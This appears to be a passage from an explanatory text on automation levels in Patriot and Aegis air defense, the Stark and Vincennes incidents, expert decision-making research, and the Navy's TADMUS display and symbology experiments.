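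The table paraphrases their scale and adds the closest Patriot or Aegis arrangement. The matches are approximate because the scale was not designed for weapons.

| Level | Division of work | Closest air-defense match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything up to telling the computer to carry out the action | An Aegis operator chooses a target unaided and orders a launch |
| 2 | The computer works out the options | No close match |
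| 3 | The computer also suggests an option, which the person need not follow | Patriot's battalion computer recommends which battery should fire |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not do it | No close match |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | Patriot in semiautomatic mode, when the operator accepts the top-ranked target |
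| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it | Patriot in automatic mode, or Aegis set to engage automatically, if the crew has enough time |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always tells the person what it did | Patriot in automatic mode with an override time of zero |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if asked | No close match for launching |
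| 9 | The computer does the whole job and decides whether to tell the person | No close match |
| 10 | The computer also decides whether to do the job at all | No close match |

Patriot's automatic mode has no fixed place on this scale because level 6 requires "plenty of time", and the time available depends on the battalion's override setting. The 30-second maximum may be enough to stop a launch that the operator already doubts, but too short to investigate a track that nobody has questioned. A widely used later version of the scale reworded level 6 as a "restricted time" for a veto, which would cover both cases without distinguishing them.

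The numbers also do not measure equal steps. Going from level 2 to level 3 adds a suggestion, while going from level 5 to level 6 means the computer acts unless the operator stops it, instead of waiting for approval. Hawley, who had been an air defense officer before working on Patriot, considered its semiautomatic mode only slightly more automated than the systems it replaced. For crews from those older systems, automatic mode was the larger change, although the scale puts it just one level above semiautomatic.

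A single number can also obscure differences in automation between parts of the same job. Suppose a Patriot crew uses semiautomatic mode for engagements and leaves identification on automatic. Launching is at level 5. Identification is closer to level 7, because the software labels track 214 hostile without operator approval. Ranking is closer to level 8, because the operator sees the new order only on request.

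Calling this arrangement level 5 doesn't show how much the officer's approval depends on the label given to the aircraft. Moving the launch decision from level 6 to level 5 would give the officer a chance to refuse, but no new information about whose aircraft it is. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens addressed this problem by rating automation separately at four stages of a task, from gathering information to carrying out the action.

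## 1987 to 1996: The Stark, the Vincennes and how air-defense officers decide

In 1987 and 1988, the crews of two American warships in the Persian Gulf made opposite mistakes about an approaching aircraft. The crew of the frigate Stark did not fire on an Iraqi jet that was attacking the ship, which in signal detection theory is a miss. The crew of the Aegis cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that they mistook for a fighter, which is a false alarm. Both crews had the aircraft on radar for several minutes beforehand and had to work out the pilot's intent themselves.

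### The Stark: an attack that looked routine

On the evening of May 17, 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, the Stark was patrolling international waters. An American radar plane reported an Iraqi Mirage fighter at about 8:00, and the Stark's own radar picked it up at 8:58. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led an inquiry into what happened next, and the US Navy (2018) released its report under the Freedom of Information Act.

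At 9:02 a petty officer told the tactical action officer (TAO) that the jet would pass within four nautical miles of the ship. A minute later, with the jet 43 miles away, the petty officer asked permission to send the standard radio warning. The TAO answered, "No, wait." At 9:05 the jet turned toward the ship, and for about two minutes nobody in the CIC noticed. When the TAO saw the turn and sent for the captain, the pilot was already launching the first of two missiles. It hit at 9:09. The Stark never fired a weapon, and thirty-seven sailors died.

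The TAO and others on watch had assumed that the jet would fly harmlessly past, and they were preparing to record its details for a report. Experience supported that assumption. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Iraqi aircraft flew over American warships every day and had flown about 330 attack missions against shipping in the previous nine months without attacking an American warship. But those missions had hit 40 other ships, and a briefing before the Stark entered the Gulf had told its officers that a deliberate attack on them was unlikely but an indiscriminate one was a significant danger.

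The watch was badly placed to recover from a wrong assumption. A fire-control technician had left the CIC, and no one was staffing the weapons control officer's station. When an ensign went to fill it, the ship's second-in-command was sitting there and had to get up. An electronic-warfare operator had switched off the audible missile alarm because it went off too easily. The captain also believed the ship was at a higher state of readiness than the TAO did.

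Three days earlier, the crew of the destroyer Coontz had handled a similar approach differently. When an Iraqi Mirage came within 39 miles, they asked the pilot for identification, turned the ship so they could aim its weapons at the jet, and put a missile on the launcher. The pilot never turned toward the ship. None of these steps required the crew to decide that the jet was hostile, and the Stark's crew could have taken them too.

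### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

After the attack on the Stark, American commanders in the Gulf received revised rules emphasizing that they did not have to wait for someone to shoot at them. By the summer of 1988, the crew of the Vincennes had heard warnings of a possible attack over the July 4 weekend and knew that Iran had moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, a shared military and civilian airfield. On July 3, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, 27 minutes late, on a scheduled flight to Dubai.

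The Navy's investigators could compare what the crew remembered with tapes from the Aegis computers. The table follows the timeline in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988). Times are in minutes from the first radar detection, and distances are in nautical miles from the ship.

| Minute | What Aegis recorded | What the watch team did or reported |
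|---|---|---|
| 0 | Track appears at 47 miles, with civilian IFF code 6760 | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 3 | 6,160 feet at 34 miles; still only the civilian code | The identification supervisor reports a military IFF code and a possible F-14 |
| 4 | 7,000 feet at 29 miles | The ship tells its task force commander that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away; one officer calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft |
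| 5 | 10,000 feet at 20 miles | The captain holds fire and radio warnings continue |
| 6 | 11,230 feet at 16 miles, speed 371 knots | The captain hears that the aircraft is descending and decides to fire |
| 7 | 12,950 feet at 10 miles, speed 385 knots, at launch | The identification supervisor remembers 7,800 feet, 445 knots and descending |

The missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet and killed all 290 people on board. The plane had climbed steadily from takeoff and stayed inside its assigned air corridor. Captain Will Rogers had known of a possible air threat for about 3 minutes and 40 seconds before deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time directing the fight with the gunboats. A gun had jammed, and a hard turn to bring the other gun to bear had thrown books and loose equipment around the CIC.

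### Where the false reports came from

The identification supervisor based the mistaken IFF report on a reply in Mode II, which only military aircraft use, with a code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The supervisor's IFF unit accepted replies only from a chosen area, called a range gate, which did not move with the aircraft. The supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, while the airliner flew toward the ship and the gate stayed near the airfield. Fogarty concluded that the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground there, because atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far.

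The military code appeared only briefly. Another watchstander, the tactical information coordinator, queried the track again and received only a Mode III reply, the type civilian aircraft use. This should have weakened confidence in the first report, although it did not prove the aircraft was civilian, because military aircraft can also reply in Mode III and Iranian ones had done so. The coordinator still believed firmly that the aircraft was an F-14.

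The reports of descending altitude are harder to explain. Fogarty found that the altitudes passed to Rogers were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. The tactical information coordinator then began reporting that it was descending, and Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds later. Fogarty suggested that the coordinator might have called out only the range, which was falling, and listeners might have mistaken it for altitude. The coordinator might also have confused range with altitude on the display.

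In *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's history office, blames a reused track number. The Vincennes first reported the airliner to other ships as track 4474. The computers then matched it with a track from the nearby frigate Sides and kept that ship's number, 4131. They reassigned 4474 to an American Navy jet that was descending toward its carrier over the Gulf of Oman. According to Cox, Rogers asked about 4474 and was told that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the Navy jet.

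Some of Fogarty's data fit this explanation. In minute 5 an operator called up track 4474 for five seconds, when the number belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. That is close to the speed some of the crew later remembered, and the airliner never flew that fast before the missiles hit it. Fogarty concluded that the data link never gave two aircraft the airliner's number at once. This rules out one kind of mix-up, but an officer could still have asked about an outdated number. Cox's explanation does not account for the coordinator's repeated reports in the last minute.

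Several crew members remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet at or before launch, but the tapes show the airliner at that height only 33 seconds after the missiles hit, as it was falling. More than nine hours after the shootdown, the ship's official report still described an F-14 descending through 7,800 feet. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* notes that Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had also first told the public that the aircraft was diving.

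### Stress and "scenario fulfillment"

Because the tapes and the testimony disagreed sharply, Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist for help. They proposed that the tactical information coordinator had experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening may unconsciously reject information that does not fit and misperceive other information so that it does. The coordinator expected an F-14 to attack, and an attacking F-14 would probably descend.

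The coordinator's position in the team may have made this worse. Fogarty found that the coordinator saw the officer running the ship's air-defense team as weak and inexperienced, and began to act as the team's leader. The coordinator feared that senior officers were forgetting the aircraft while they fought the gunboats, so took every chance to speak on the internal voice circuit and was reportedly yelling by the end.

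Scenario fulfillment is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is limited. The two specialists arrived after the formal hearings had closed and were explaining one person's behavior in retrospect. Fogarty wrote only that stress and unconscious distortion "may have played a major role". Three other watchstanders supported the coordinator's belief that the aircraft was descending, but the inquiry could not establish whether they had reached that belief independently. The tapes did not record what Rogers and the other senior officers had displayed on their consoles, so nobody knows whether they misread the correct altitude or never looked at it.

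### Crew, displays or command?

The officers who reviewed Fogarty's report disagreed about how much these errors mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the report of a rapid descent may have been "pivotal". The senior air-warfare officer, who sat beside Rogers, had passed that report on without checking it against the readout on the console, and Crist issued him a letter of censure. Crowe doubted that the altitude had settled the decision. Even without the F-14 label, he argued, the track would have stayed "unidentified, assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. The Secretary of Defense sided with Crowe and had the letter withdrawn.

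Fogarty judged that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had had only the computer's data. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* had already reported from leaked findings that the operators were at fault. But the design itself made it hard to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Rogers and the other senior officers followed the battle on large screens that could not show a track's current altitude, so an officer had to read the altitude on a smaller display, remember it, and check again later.

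The large screens could, however, show a short typed label, and in minute 3 an operator tagged the track "F-14". The screens then showed everyone the team's conclusion but not the altitude, which might have made them doubt it. Fogarty recommended adding an option to show altitude on the large screens and investigating a way to make the IFF gate follow the selected aircraft. Crowe wanted a direct indication of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the Secretary of Defense announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators.

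Other critics blamed Rogers's command of the ship. Cox describes Rogers as particularly aggressive and reports that the Vincennes had entered Iranian waters in pursuit of the gunboats. Film from a camera team on board shows confusion and cheering among the crew. Some officers on other ships thought Rogers had created the emergency. Fogarty, by contrast, found that Rogers had acted prudently on the information available, but criticized how the watch team was organized. The senior air-warfare officer had to advise Rogers and act as the ship's main radio talker, which left less time to assess the track.

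On the Sides, about 18 miles away, Commander David Carlson watched the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat. According to a 1993 case study from the U.S. Naval Institute, he thought the track had not behaved like a combat aircraft. An experienced officer could therefore read the evidence correctly, but Carlson had an easier task because the airliner was not flying toward the Sides. He did not pass on his assessment because he assumed that the Aegis cruiser had a better picture.

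These explanations are compatible. A better altitude display would have corrected one serious error, but it would not have ended the gunfight or made the pilot answer the radio. Crowe may be right that Rogers would have fired anyway.

### How experienced people decide

The standard theory of good decision-making in the 1980s did not describe what these officers were doing. In that theory, as Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996) describe it in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, a person lists the options, chooses and weights the criteria, scores every option on every criterion, and picks the option with the highest total. The Vincennes crew had four minutes and was also fighting gunboats, which left too little time to follow these steps.

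Researchers in a new field, naturalistic decision making, set out to learn what experienced people do instead. They studied nurses, pilots, military commanders and others at work, where information is uncertain, time is short and mistakes are serious. *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993) collected much of the early research. One of the field's main methods was a long interview about a real incident. The expert tells the story, and the interviewer goes back over it to build a timeline and find the points where a decision was possible. At each point the interviewer asks what the expert noticed, what they expected to happen, and whether they considered doing anything else.

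The psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues first used such interviews with fire commanders in the 1980s. Most commanders said they had not compared any options, although the researchers had expected them to compare perhaps two. They said they had recognized the kind of fire they faced and known what to do. Klein called this a recognition-primed decision, in which an expert recognizes the type of situation and takes the first workable action it suggests.

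The model has three variants. In the simplest, the expert recognizes the situation as typical and so knows which cues to watch, what to expect next, what goals are realistic and what action usually works. For example, an officer who sees an unidentified aircraft approaching orders a radio warning.

In the second variant, the situation is unclear or something unexpected happens, so the expert has to diagnose the situation before acting. In the third, the expert understands the situation but is unsure about the action, and imagines carrying it out. If the imagined action goes wrong, the expert changes it or tries another. The expert still considers one action at a time and takes the first that seems good enough, which may not be the best available.

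### Matching features and building stories

An expert can diagnose a situation by matching features or by building a story. To match features, the expert compares the situation with patterns remembered from earlier cases. A track that flies high and fast along an air corridor and gives a civilian IFF reply matches the pattern of an airliner. When facts are missing or seem to contradict each other, people build a story by working out a sequence of causes that would explain the evidence.

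An officer would need a story to explain Track 214, the imagined fighter with a broken transponder, because its silence and route match an attacker's. The story might be that enemy fire damaged a friendly aircraft, which is now taking the shortest way home. The officer could check this by asking other units whether they know of a damaged fighter.

Air defense often produces such conflicts. Hutchins and colleagues estimate that an officer with complete data would use about twelve variables to judge an aircraft's identity and intent, and the values of many of these overlap between threats and non-threats. Officers generally do not regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as a threat, and they worry more about one below 10,000 feet. Between those heights, altitude alone is weak evidence of intent. Flight 655 spent its last two minutes in that range, so whether it was climbing or descending became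 more important than its height.

### What Navy officers did

In *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center*, Kaempf, Miller and Wolf (1993) studied the decisions anti-air warfare officers on an Aegis cruiser had to make, the strategies they used, and the cues they needed. Kaempf, Klein and colleagues (1996) published *Decision Making in Complex Naval Command-and-Control Environments* in the journal *Human Factors*.

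Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Decision Support System*, a paper from the Navy research program that the two incidents prompted, summarize results that they credit to the 1993 work by Kaempf, Wolf and Miller:

| Task | Strategy | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing the situation | Matching features to past experience | 87% |
| Assessing the situation | Building a story to explain events | 12% |
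| Choosing an action | Recognizing a tactic that applies under the rules of engagement | 94% |
| Choosing an action | Working out a strategy from previous experience | 6% |

The first two figures are shares of the information exchanges involved in assessing a situation, and the last two are shares of the actions selected. The summary has no separate category for comparing options side by side, which is the core of the standard theory.

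The 94% figure fits Klein's model, but it may reflect naval procedure as much as human psychology. Officers whose captain has already planned the responses have less need to compare actions during a fight. How they assess the situation is therefore especially important. Once the team on the Vincennes believed that an F-14 was ignoring their warnings, the response had largely been decided in advance. Story building may also matter more than its 12% suggests, because people rely on it in the ambiguous cases where a mistaken shootdown is most likely.

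None of these shares measures how often the officers were right. Interviews about past incidents are also limited by memory. Witnesses from the Vincennes sincerely remembered an altitude that the aircraft reached only after the missiles hit. Officers may similarly misremember how they made a decision, and one who briefly considered a second option and dropped it might not recall it at all.

Morrison and colleagues report some evidence that does not depend on such memories. In simulated missions near a coast, the communications of experienced teams also showed mostly feature matching, followed by a choice among planned responses. Officers in these tests made errors resembling those reported from the Vincennes. They confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, and remembered climbing tracks as descending. Some kept their first assessment of a threat through the whole scenario, regardless of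 new information. The simulations were hectic but put the teams in no real danger, so these mistakes do not seem to require combat.

Shattuck and Miller criticize naturalistic research for concentrating on people and paying too little attention to the technology they use. The criticism applies well to a combat information center, where officers seldom see the aircraft itself. They rely on a pattern of symbols, labels and spoken reports, and an expert who reads that pattern correctly may still misjudge the situation if one of the labels is false.

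### When recognition fails

Klein's model can describe both incidents. The Stark's officers recognized a routine Iraqi mission, and they were right about most of it, so they expected the jet to pass by. Its turn toward the ship should have led them to reconsider, but they did not notice the turn until the pilot was firing. A crew that relies on recognition also needs someone to watch for events that would contradict its assessment.

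The officers on the Vincennes put together a story in which the gunboats, an Iranian patrol plane to the west and the approaching aircraft were all part of one coordinated attack. The patrol plane could be supplying targeting information. The aircraft's failure to answer the radio fitted this story. The absence of signals from an F-14's radar could also fit, since a pilot can fly with the radar off. Rogers did take the missing radar signals seriously enough to hold fire at 20 miles. But further evidence does little to test a story when almost any observation can be made to fit it.

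Psychologists in the tradition of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky would see familiar biases here. Kahneman and Tversky's experiments, which began around 1970, showed that people often judge by mental shortcuts, or heuristics, that cause predictable errors. People overestimate the chance of events that come easily to mind, such as the attack on the Stark. They also look for evidence that supports what they already believe, and they neglect base rates, meaning how common each possibility is. These psychologists would therefore distrust an expert's feeling of recognition, especially since simple statistical formulas have often matched or beaten expert judgment in fields such as clinical psychology.

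The base rate in this case depends on which aircraft are counted. More than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf each week, which suggests that an unknown aircraft was probably an airliner. But Fogarty also reports that of the 150 challenges American ships issued in the month before the shootdown, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. An officer who relied on the challenge figures would expect an aircraft worth challenging to be military. However, those figures are biased because crews mostly challenge aircraft that already look suspicious.

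Klein and other naturalistic researchers replied that many of the experiments gave people problems they had no relevant experience with and removed the cues that experts rely on. They also argued that it is easy to call a judgment biased once the outcome is known. In their view, many bad decisions come from poor information or too little experience, and the reasoning may have been sound. This is a partial defense of the Vincennes crew, who were working with a false IFF report. But the correct altitude was available on their consoles, and one officer had said the aircraft might be commercial.

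### When to trust an expert's intuition

Kahneman and Klein spent several years trying to work out where they disagreed, and published a joint paper in 2009, "Conditions for Intuitive Expertise". They agreed that skilled intuition is a form of recognition and that it deserves trust only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that the available cues predict what will happen, and the person must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn what the cues mean. Chess and firefighting largely meet these conditions, while stock picking and long-range political forecasting do not.

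They also agreed that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. A person can feel sure because a story is coherent, even when it rests on little evidence. Rogers told the inquiry that he had the highest possible confidence in key members of the watch team. Under the 2009 conditions, a captain should instead ask how often the team had made this kind of judgment before and learned whether it was right.

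Air-defense officers probably meet the conditions for some parts of their work but not for others. They handle hundreds of ordinary tracks, so they can learn what an airliner's climb looks like or which planned response fits which situation. They have less chance to learn to judge hostile intent, because real attacks are rare. The Vincennes had never been in combat before that day. The cues to intent are also less dependable, because an enemy can imitate civilian traffic. American crews had seen Iranian military aircraft use every IFF mode and sometimes follow commercial air routes.

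Crews also get poor feedback. When they warn an unknown aircraft and it turns away, they seldom learn whether they stopped an attack or turned away an airliner. They may become more confident with each encounter without becoming more accurate. For the Stark's officers, by contrast, hundreds of Iraqi flights had passed American ships without attacking, and each one seemed to confirm that the next would do the same.

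## The 1990s: Displays and track symbols tested with Navy officers

After the Stark and Vincennes incidents, the Navy started a research program that could test in a laboratory whether a better display would change a captain's decision. This can't be tested at sea, because an encounter can't be rerun. *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Program Study* (Riffenburgh, 1991) describes the program as a joint effort of two Navy laboratories, sponsored by the Office of Naval Technology. The Naval Ocean Systems Center in San Diego worked on displays and decision aids, and the Naval Training Systems Center in Orlando worked on stress and training. The researchers wanted to help officers make good decisions in stressful situations, rather than to reduce the stress itself.

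The researchers built a simulator from six networked personal computers, each simulating a console in the CIC of an Aegis cruiser. In one planned scenario, the cruiser is escorting another American ship in the Persian Gulf when an aircraft appears from behind Iran's mountains on an erratic course. The pilot does not answer challenges, but the crew picks up a distress call from someone who claims to be an Iraqi pilot escaping internment in Iran. The aircraft then descends from 8,000 to 5,000 feet and heads for the escorted ship. The team has its last chance to react when the aircraft is 32 nautical miles away and flying at 400 knots, which puts it about five minutes out.

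The scenarios had no definite ending because, as Hutchins and Kowalski (1993) explain in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, many real encounters end with the aircraft simply flying away. The open endings made the simulation more realistic but left the researchers without a correct outcome to score, so they scored the steps officers took during the scenarios. Riffenburgh planned to have experienced officers go through the scenarios first and agree on a value for each possible decision. A standard set this way reflects what trained officers typically do, which may not be the right thing to do.

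### What officers missed on existing displays

Hutchins and Kowalski ran ten pilot sessions and counted 148 errors from observers' reports. The most common was losing the tactical picture (33 errors), followed by failing to act on information from within the team (21) and being slow to detect or respond to an important track (15). In one scenario, team members repeatedly gave the number of a neutral track when they meant a hostile aircraft, even when ordering action against the hostile aircraft. Cox suspects a similar mix-up occurred aboard the Vincennes.

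The teams also did little to test their assumptions about a pilot's intent. Only one team turned its ship to see whether an approaching aircraft would change course to follow it, although this could have shown whether the pilot was heading for the ship or just passing by.

Hutchins and colleagues then ran a baseline experiment with six pairs of officers, each a commanding officer and a TAO. Navy personnel working with the researchers filled the other four positions, because the skill of the supporting crew had varied widely in the pilot sessions. Each pair went through four scenarios, which each lasted about 25 minutes and included 11 to 14 important tracks among many others.

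The researchers counted an error as tactically significant if it could cost lives or cause serious political embarrassment. They found an average of 14 such errors, with a range of 9 to 22. The officers took only about half the actions the rules of engagement required. Most errors were omissions, such as doing nothing when an aircraft came close enough to launch a missile at the ship. Some officers dismissed an aircraft as harmless because it had passed its closest point to the ship, although it was still within launch range. Others forgot whether the team had already warned an aircraft or how the pilot had responded.

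Officers wrongly engaged an aircraft only twice. Both times, the mistake was failing either to identify the aircraft or to warn it first, and the aircraft may well have been a proper target. The experiment therefore gives little information about how often officers would shoot down a harmless aircraft.

Hutchins and colleagues attribute many of the errors to overloaded memory. The consoles showed an aircraft's current altitude as a number. To notice that track 7022 was descending, an officer had to remember that it had been at 14,000 feet a minute earlier, see that it was now at 10,000, and subtract, often after checking several other tracks in between. This explanation is plausible, but the baseline experiment used only one kind of display, so it could not show that a different one would prevent the errors.

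### The prototype decision support system

The San Diego team designed a prototype display for the commanding officer and the TAO. Interviews had suggested that officers mostly match features to past cases, but build stories when the evidence conflicts, so Morrison and colleagues gave each kind of reasoning its own parts of the screen, called modules. The table describes a revised version from 1996, but also includes the comparison with norms, which the team had dropped by then.

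| Module | What the officer sees | Reasoning it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Track profile | The track's altitude and distance from the ship over time, with the weapon ranges of both sides | Matching features |
| Comparison with norms | Colored squares showing how well the track fits a typical threat | Matching features |
| Response manager | A chart of preplanned actions, when each is due and which the team has taken | Recognizing the usual response |
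| Basis for assessment | Evidence for and against the current assessment, missing data and assumptions | Building a story |
| Alerts and priority list | New events, and the most urgent tracks in order | Directing attention to the right track |
| Track summary | Current data, IFF replies and an arrow for climbing or descending | Quick checks for either kind of reasoning |

On the Vincennes, a track profile would have shown Flight 655 as a rising line, so officers would not have needed to remember its earlier altitudes. The basis for assessment display would help more with Track 214, the friendly fighter with the broken transponder. It could list the missing IFF reply and the route from enemy territory as evidence of a threat, along with the assumptions behind that assessment, such as that the aircraft is carrying a weapon. An officer who saw that assumption might send a friendly fighter to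 look at the aircraft.

The designers wanted to support decisions without automating them, so they avoided filtering the data. But the prototype still ranked the tracks and made its own threat assessments. Officers who tested it asked for a way to override both.

### Did the prototype help?

In the evaluation, eight experienced teams each went through four crowded, ambiguous peacekeeping scenarios, two with their usual displays alone and two with the prototype added. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not favor either condition. Observers checked once a minute and found the officers attending to the prototype 66% of the time.

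At set points in each scenario, the researchers asked the officers which tracks mattered most and compared their answers with those of five independent experts. Teams with the prototype named significantly more of the critical tracks early and midway through the scenario. The difference disappeared late in the scenario, perhaps because the dangerous tracks were obvious by then.

The teams were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats when they had the prototype. In signal detection terms, this could mean that they were more sensitive to threats or just that they had a more lenient criterion for acting. Morrison and colleagues do not report how often teams took defensive action against harmless aircraft, which would help to tell the two apart. Teams with the prototype did not issue more warnings or aim fire-control radar at more tracks, which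 is some evidence that they had not simply become more aggressive.

The changes in voice communications matched the information on the screen. Teams with the prototype exchanged less sensor data by voice and asked fewer clarifying questions about speed, altitude and electronic signals. They asked just as often where a track was on the map, which the researchers had expected because the tested version was not linked to the map. The improvement followed the display's contents so closely that it probably did not come merely from officers trying harder with a new device.

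Some other differences were not statistically significant. With the prototype, teams spent a slightly larger share of their communications on the critical tracks. They also asked more often which track an unclear order referred to. This may have been a good sign, since officers tended to refer to tracks more precisely with the prototype.

The officers rated the system's usefulness at 5.97 out of 7, but they disliked the comparison-with-norms module and did not use it as the designers had intended. This is surprising because the module was meant to support feature matching, the officers' most common strategy. Experienced officers may prefer to do the matching themselves, using a track profile that shows what the aircraft has done.

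The evaluation could not show how much each module contributed. The published results also did not include an error count like the baseline experiment's, so they do not show how many of those 14 errors the prototype would have prevented. Officers rated the basis-for-assessment module highly for helping to avoid attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft, but their ratings are much weaker evidence than a measured fall in such attacks would be.

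### Symbols and realistic icons

Before officers examine a track in detail, they have to find it on a map that may show hundreds. The Navy's traditional symbols came from the Naval Tactical Data System (NTDS). Winters, Hildebrand and colleagues explain in *Building Situation Awareness* that the shape of an NTDS symbol shows which side a track is on and whether it is in the air, on the surface or underwater. Newer displays also show the side by color.

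In a later military standard, MIL-STD-2525B, a letter or small picture inside the symbol shows the type of aircraft or ship, such as F for a fighter. A frame with no bottom means an aircraft, and a rounded frame means a friendly track. Blue is friendly, red hostile, green neutral and yellow unknown. A line called a leader extends from the symbol in the direction of travel, and a longer leader means a higher speed.

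Some newer displays instead used realistic icons, which are miniature pictures of aircraft and ships, often in a three-dimensional view. *Searching for Tracks Imaged as Symbols or Realistic Icons* (Smallman, Oonk and colleagues, 2001) compared these icons with symbols. Thirty-two students searched 48 tracks for six of a given kind, such as fighters or aircraft heading north. Each student saw either symbols or icons, in either a flat view from above or a three-dimensional view.

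Students who searched for a type of aircraft or ship were about 5.3 seconds faster with symbols than with icons. Nearly all of the difference came from the three-dimensional icons, which also had an error rate above 20%. When students searched for a heading, the error rate with these icons was more than 36%, compared with an average of about 2% in the other three conditions. One reason is that an icon's shape has to show both an aircraft's heading and whether it is climbing. In a three-dimensional view, a level aircraft flying northeast can look like one that is climbing toward the east.

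Real aircraft also tend to look alike, while a designer can make symbols as distinct as necessary. But students found tracks of a given speed about 4.9 seconds faster with icons. In the flat view they also found headings faster with icons, because the whole icon pointed in the direction of travel. Smallman and colleagues therefore proposed a hybrid "symbicon", with a standard symbol's letter inside an outline shaped like the aircraft.

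Smallman and colleagues also examined why an earlier study had found that people spotted descending aircraft faster in a three-dimensional view. In that study, people using the flat display had to select each aircraft and read a number, while the three-dimensional icons visibly tilted. When Smallman and colleagues gave both displays equivalent visual cues, people were faster with the flat symbols. A flat display can therefore show altitude well if it has an explicit mark, such as a vertical line for height and an arrow for climbing or descending.

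Winters and colleagues used a more experienced group of 45 people, 25 of them on active duty in the Navy, and a scene with almost 300 tracks and other marked points. The three-dimensional display gave no advantage, even in estimating altitude. Putting more of the relevant information inside the symbols improved response times by 40% to 60% in two of the four tasks. For example, a tanker's MIL-STD-2525B symbol contained the letters OT, so an operator could find tankers without selecting each ship to read its type.

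These experiments tested how quickly people could find and read labels, but not whether they would notice a wrong one. A clear symbol could make a wrong label more persuasive. The easily read "F-14" tag on the Vincennes's large screens helped spread the misidentification.

### Changes that nobody noticed

The Stark's crew missed the Iraqi jet's turn for about two minutes. Change blindness is the failure to notice even a large change in a scene when attention is briefly elsewhere. DiVita, Obermayer and colleagues (2004), in *Verification of the Change Blindness Phenomenon While Managing Critical Events*, found it on a simulated naval combat display with only eight objects. On nearly a third of the trials, participants needed at least two attempts to pick out the object that had changed. On 15% of trials, they made three wrong choices and then did no better than random guessing.

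Army research produced similar results. In a study by the psychologist Paula Durlach, people detected fewer than half of the icon changes that happened just as they finished another task. *Detection of icon appearance and disappearance on a digital situation awareness display* reports that people noticed a single change 79.6% of the time, but noticed all three changes only 37% of the time when three happened at once.

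One remedy is to have software record the changes. In Smallman and St. John's *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool*, undergraduates monitored a simulated airspace and sometimes left it for a minute to do mental arithmetic. With an ordinary display, they correctly identified only 34% of the critical changes, and their confidence in their ability fell by 26% after they tried the task. The researchers' tool, CHEX, listed each change in a table, and selecting an entry highlighted the aircraft on the map. On a crowded display, CHEX improved the speed of identifying changes by 80% over the ordinary display and by 40% over one that also drew red circles around changed aircraft.

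A second experiment tested instant replay, which many people expect to work well. St. John, Smallman and Manes, in *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, had 35 members of the public watch about 50 aircraft, with interruptions of 30 seconds or two minutes. Participants using CHEX missed no changes and responded 57% faster than those with the ordinary display. Basic replay was no better than the ordinary display overall, and it was slower when the researchers analyzed easy and hard changes separately. Participants still used it about 30 times in each 15-minute scenario. Small red markers on changed aircraft reduced missed changes, but participants often guessed wrong about what had changed.

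These results favor CHEX partly because, in the researchers' task, the software correctly detected every change that participants had to report. The experiments are good evidence that a linked list presents such changes better than circles or replay. They do not show whether software could decide which changes matter in a real battle, or how a crew would respond if the list left one out.

### Design principles and their use at sea

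The experiments provide good support for showing an aircraft's recent behavior so that officers do not have to remember it. A display should also show how old each piece of information is. In the revised prototype, alerts showed how long ago an event had happened instead of the clock time, because officers wanted to know its age. Aboard the Vincennes, the military IFF reply appeared only briefly, but it influenced the crew's view of the aircraft for the rest of the encounter. If the display had shown the reply's age, someone might have checked it again.

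Showing the evidence behind a label, and how uncertain it is, has less direct experimental support. *Subjective Evaluation of Human-Computer Interface Options for a Tactical Decision Support System* (Rummel, 1995) describes an early version of the comparison with norms that separately marked data that fitted a type of aircraft, data that did not, and data that were uncertain. Officers found the basis for assessment useful when evidence conflicted and they had time to read it, but they mostly used the quicker modules. The evidence against a label should therefore appear where officers already look, for example as a climb arrow beside the altitude.

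Designers also have to keep such evidence visible when they reduce clutter. In *Heuristic Automation for Decluttering Tactical Displays*, St. John, Manes and colleagues (2004) tested an algorithm that dimmed the symbols of aircraft it rated as less threatening. Dimming the symbols seems safer than removing them, because an officer can still see an aircraft that the algorithm has misclassified as harmless.

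Some of these ideas were slow to reach ships. In 1988, Crowe had called for displays to show directly whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Eight years later, Morrison and colleagues still described the altitude arrow as unique to their prototype and wrote that officers using conventional systems had to work out the altitude trend themselves.

By about 2002, according to Winters and colleagues, most tactical displays in use or planned for the Navy's surface warships had color-coded symbols. Some kept the NTDS shapes, and some used realistic three-dimensional icons. Navy operators had liked these icons since they first appeared on ships, even though people searching for a particular type of aircraft or ship performed worst with them.

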